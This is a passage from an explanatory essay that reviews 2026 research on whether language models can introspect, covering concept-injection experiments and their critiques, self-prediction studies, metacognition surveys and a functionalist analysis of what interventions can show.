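The comparison somewhat favors the classifiers, which were trained on 450 examples, while the models had 30 to learn from. But it shows that the names alone contain enough information to match the models' performance. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers relied on something as simple as how common each name is.

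The shuffled labels are harder to interpret. A person could not report the activity of an arbitrary group of her nerve cells either, but she may be able to report that she is angry. Similarly, a model might have access to some of its states but not to a direction researchers chose at random. Singh and colleagues claim only that the earlier results do not require privileged access, which seems right.

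### Injected thoughts and obsessive prompts

A model that detects an injected concept must have a kind of privileged access to its own state, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. Singh and colleagues object that in Lindsey's trials, the model's state was unusual exactly when someone had injected a concept, so a model that could detect only that something was unusual would have done just as well.

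They could not run Lindsey's test on the Claude models because outsiders cannot access those models' internal states, so they used five open models. They also added trials in which they injected nothing but began the prompt with lines such as "You are obsessed with" followed by a concept. In one version of the test, a model could report either an injected thought or nothing. In another, it could also report that someone had manipulated the prompt. The table gives the percentage of each answer for two of the models, leaving out invalid answers.

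| Model | What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | Nothing | 100.0 | 0.0 | not offered |
| | Injection | 86.9 | 10.9 | not offered |
| | Obsessive prompt | 51.5 | 48.5 | not offered |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
| | Injection | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| | Obsessive prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

Gemma reported an injected thought more than four times as often after an obsessive prompt as after a real injection. It had no other way to report that something was odd, but its reports did not track injections specifically. When Llama received an injection, it attributed the anomaly to the prompt almost as often as to an injection. When the question was worded differently, it did little better than chance and tended to choose "injected thought". Qwen-2.5-72B almost never reported anything.

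However, Llama's answers in the table varied somewhat with the condition. When it reported some kind of interference, it called the interference an injection 52 per cent of the time after real injections, 38 per cent after obsessive prompts and 34 per cent when nothing had happened. Llama could have a weak ability to tell these cases apart, or it might use "injected thought" for whatever seems most unusual.

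The position of the injection may matter too. Singh and colleagues report each model's results at the layer where it detected injections most accurately, which for Llama was layer 2 of 80. Nearly the whole network then processes the injected concept, much as it would process a word in the prompt, so the two may be hard to tell apart. Lindsey's injections worked best much later in the network.

Singh and colleagues thank Lindsey for his comments and Steinmetz Yalon for sharing data, but none of the researchers they criticise seems to have published a reply. Lindsey had already suggested that a mechanism for detecting anomalies might explain his results, and he claims only that the models have a limited, functional kind of awareness. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether "introspective" is the right word.

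Other work supports the idea that models detect anomalies without identifying them. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that open models could detect an injection even when they could not reliably identify the concept. The models tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple". Lederman and Mahowald do not think this rules out introspection, and they argue that it fits leading theories in philosophy and psychology.

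### A mechanism for noticing injections

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026, with Lindsey as a co-author) examines the internals of open models to find out how they detect injections. Although it came out before Singh and colleagues' paper, it helps to answer the objection that the mechanism might be trivial.

The simplest mechanism for detecting injected concepts would be a single direction in the network's activity that makes "yes" more likely. The model would then detect concepts that pointed that way but not their opposites. Macar and colleagues tested this in Gemma-3-27B by injecting the difference between two concepts and, separately, its opposite. For pairs of concepts that the model often detected, both versions led to a report in 23.3 per cent of cases, which a single direction could not produce.

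They instead found a two-stage mechanism. Some features soon after the injected layer respond to unusual activity, with different features responding to different concepts. These features suppress a shared set of later "gate" features, which otherwise make the model answer no. Naming the concept depends mostly on other mechanisms in later layers. The two-stage mechanism resembles the Othello network, where many local rules contribute to one record of the board. Each early feature may be a crude detector, but their combined effect on the gates is a better candidate for a state that means "something is unusual". It would be useful to know whether an obsessive prompt suppresses the same gates.

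Training affects the model's reports. Before the training that turns it into an assistant, Gemma reported injected thoughts on 42.3 per cent of control trials and about as often on injection trials. When Macar and colleagues altered the finished model by removing a direction associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent, while false alarms rose only from 0 to 7.3 per cent. The finished model therefore had enough information to detect many of the injections it failed to report.

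Changes in wording can also have large effects. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model was 75.2 per cent accurate without background information about introspection, but only 37.9 per cent accurate with it. The same information helped a Qwen model. So a low score in one of these tests is weak evidence that a model has no access to its state.

### Predicting one's own answers

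A model might also know what it is going to do. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, define this ability computationally. Let π(*a*|*s*) be the probability that a model produces the word *a* after the text *s*. For any function *f*, the model is *f*-introspective if it can accurately compute

*f*(π(*a*|*s*), *s*)

directly, without first writing out its answer or reasoning. If *f* picks out the second word of an answer, an *f*-introspective model can say what that word will be. Naphade and colleagues call this *policy introspection*, because π is the model's policy for producing words. *Mechanistic introspection* would also require computing something about the model's parameters or internal activity, which they did not test.

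In their 796 test items, models predict a particular word of their own answer or their choice in an ethical dilemma, identify which question led to one of their answers, or guess a word from clues they wrote. The ten models in their results got between 38 and 60 per cent of the word predictions right. All ten scored above 90 per cent on the clue task, so it hardly separates them. Models generally predicted themselves better than other models predicted them, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time (*p* = 0.021).

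This is some evidence of privileged access, but a second copy of build B would predict the first perfectly without representing anything about it. Similarly, a language model could start working out its answer and read off the word. Singh and colleagues make this objection to an earlier study of self-prediction and conclude that such a simulation need not involve second-order computation.

Two further results from Naphade and colleagues fit this explanation. They trained a small model to begin its answers to certain questions with arbitrary words. The model then became better at predicting those words, without being trained to predict itself. It may simply have learned to associate each question with a word. They also asked models to predict which option in a dilemma they would choose after reasoning about it. GPT-5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual choices than its immediate answers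 were. In a different model, Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction spread attention more evenly over the text, which accounted for 23.9 per cent of the change in its answer in the case they examined. Naphade and colleagues suggest that this leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model is thinking more carefully about the dilemma, which doesn't require it to think about itself.

Singh and colleagues consider another study, by Dillon Plunkett and colleagues, the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett's team trained two versions of GPT-4o to make choices for imaginary people, using randomly generated weights for features of things such as flats and refrigerators. The training examples never stated the weights. When asked how much each feature mattered, the models gave answers that correlated with the weights behind their choices at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a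 perfect match. For models without this training, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense could not explain the result. However, training might have stored a separate fact about what the model prefers, which the model could report without monitoring how it makes a choice.

### Confidence and what models do with it

Models rarely encounter injected thoughts outside laboratories, but they often have to judge whether an answer is right. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, survey this wider field and conclude that language models are "not yet capable of robust metacognition". They report that models are often overconfident and that results vary with the task, the model and the way researchers measure confidence.

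One measure in the survey, the M-ratio, compares how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones with how well it should, given its ability at the task. A ratio of 1 means the confidence uses all the information behind the answer. Studies that asked models to state their confidence found ratios of about 0.62 to 0.92, while a study that used the probabilities the models assigned to words found about 0.85 to 1.05. The studies tested different models on different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a model's stated confidence can leave out information that its internal state contains. When asked to give their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, models gave one of three values more than 75 per cent of the time.

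Models can also use a cue to judge what they know. Lindsey cites earlier work in which the mechanism for judging whether a model knew about a person or thing seemed to be separate from the one for retrieving the facts. This resembles the feeling of knowing in people, which can depend on how familiar a question is. Lindsey doesn't count the model's mechanism as introspection, but if human judgements based on familiarity are metacognitive, it is unclear why the model's could not be.

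The gap between models and people may be bigger in control than in monitoring. According to Liu and colleagues, models can predict better than chance whether they will succeed at a task, but they often do not use this information to change what they do. They are also poor at deciding how to divide limited effort among several problems. In Nelson and Narens's terms, these models have some monitoring but little control.

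### What an intervention can settle

These experiments are useful to a mainstream functionalist because they distinguish mechanisms that look the same in ordinary behaviour. The state reader and the input reader have different internal organisations, and adding 4 to B's sum reveals which is which.

An input-output functionalist can object that the engineer has tampered with B, so we can't learn anything about the intact system from the result. She could also count the injection as another input, just as she could count the cost of a false alarm as one. But that cost is a fact about the plant that a wire could carry to the monitor, whereas the injection changes a state inside B. If she counted every possible change to an internal state as an input, her view would be hard to distinguish from mainstream functionalism.

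The result of a single intervention may still be consistent with several mechanisms. Suppose engineers want to detect tampering with B's sum. One design reports tampering whenever the sum is above 4, the highest value it normally reaches. Another calculates the expected sum from the sensor readings and reports any difference. If someone adds 5 while the pump is cool and still, both designs detect it. If someone adds 4 instead, only the second design detects it, because a sum of 4 is within the normal range but wrong for those readings.

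Singh and colleagues illustrate the first kind of design with a hypothetical rule that reports tampering whenever a network's activity is too strong. They compare it to the metal strip in a thermostat, which responds to temperature, though calling it a representation of temperature adds little. They would be more willing to treat a state as a representation of the model's own processing if it responded to several relevant kinds of abnormality, could be separated from simple cues such as strong activity, and affected other processes, for example by making the model hedge its answers. Researchers can test for each of these properties by intervening on the network.

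The last of them matters most to a mainstream functionalist, because a state that leads only to the word "yes" has as narrow a role as B's sum. Lindsey's two experiments show that internal states can affect a model's reports of injected thoughts and its judgements about whether it intended an answer. But the effects were strongest at different layers, and he concludes that they probably depend on different mechanisms. Nobody has yet shown that a single state in a language model has both effects.

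Even if someone did, functionalists would have to decide whether two jobs were enough. If metacognition requires only that one process track and correct another, engineers could meet the requirement by letting the second design reset B's sum, provided that B's sum counts as cognitive. If metacognition also requires goals, or a concept of one's own mind, the device falls far short. More interventions would show more about what the device does, but they could not show which of these requirements is correct.
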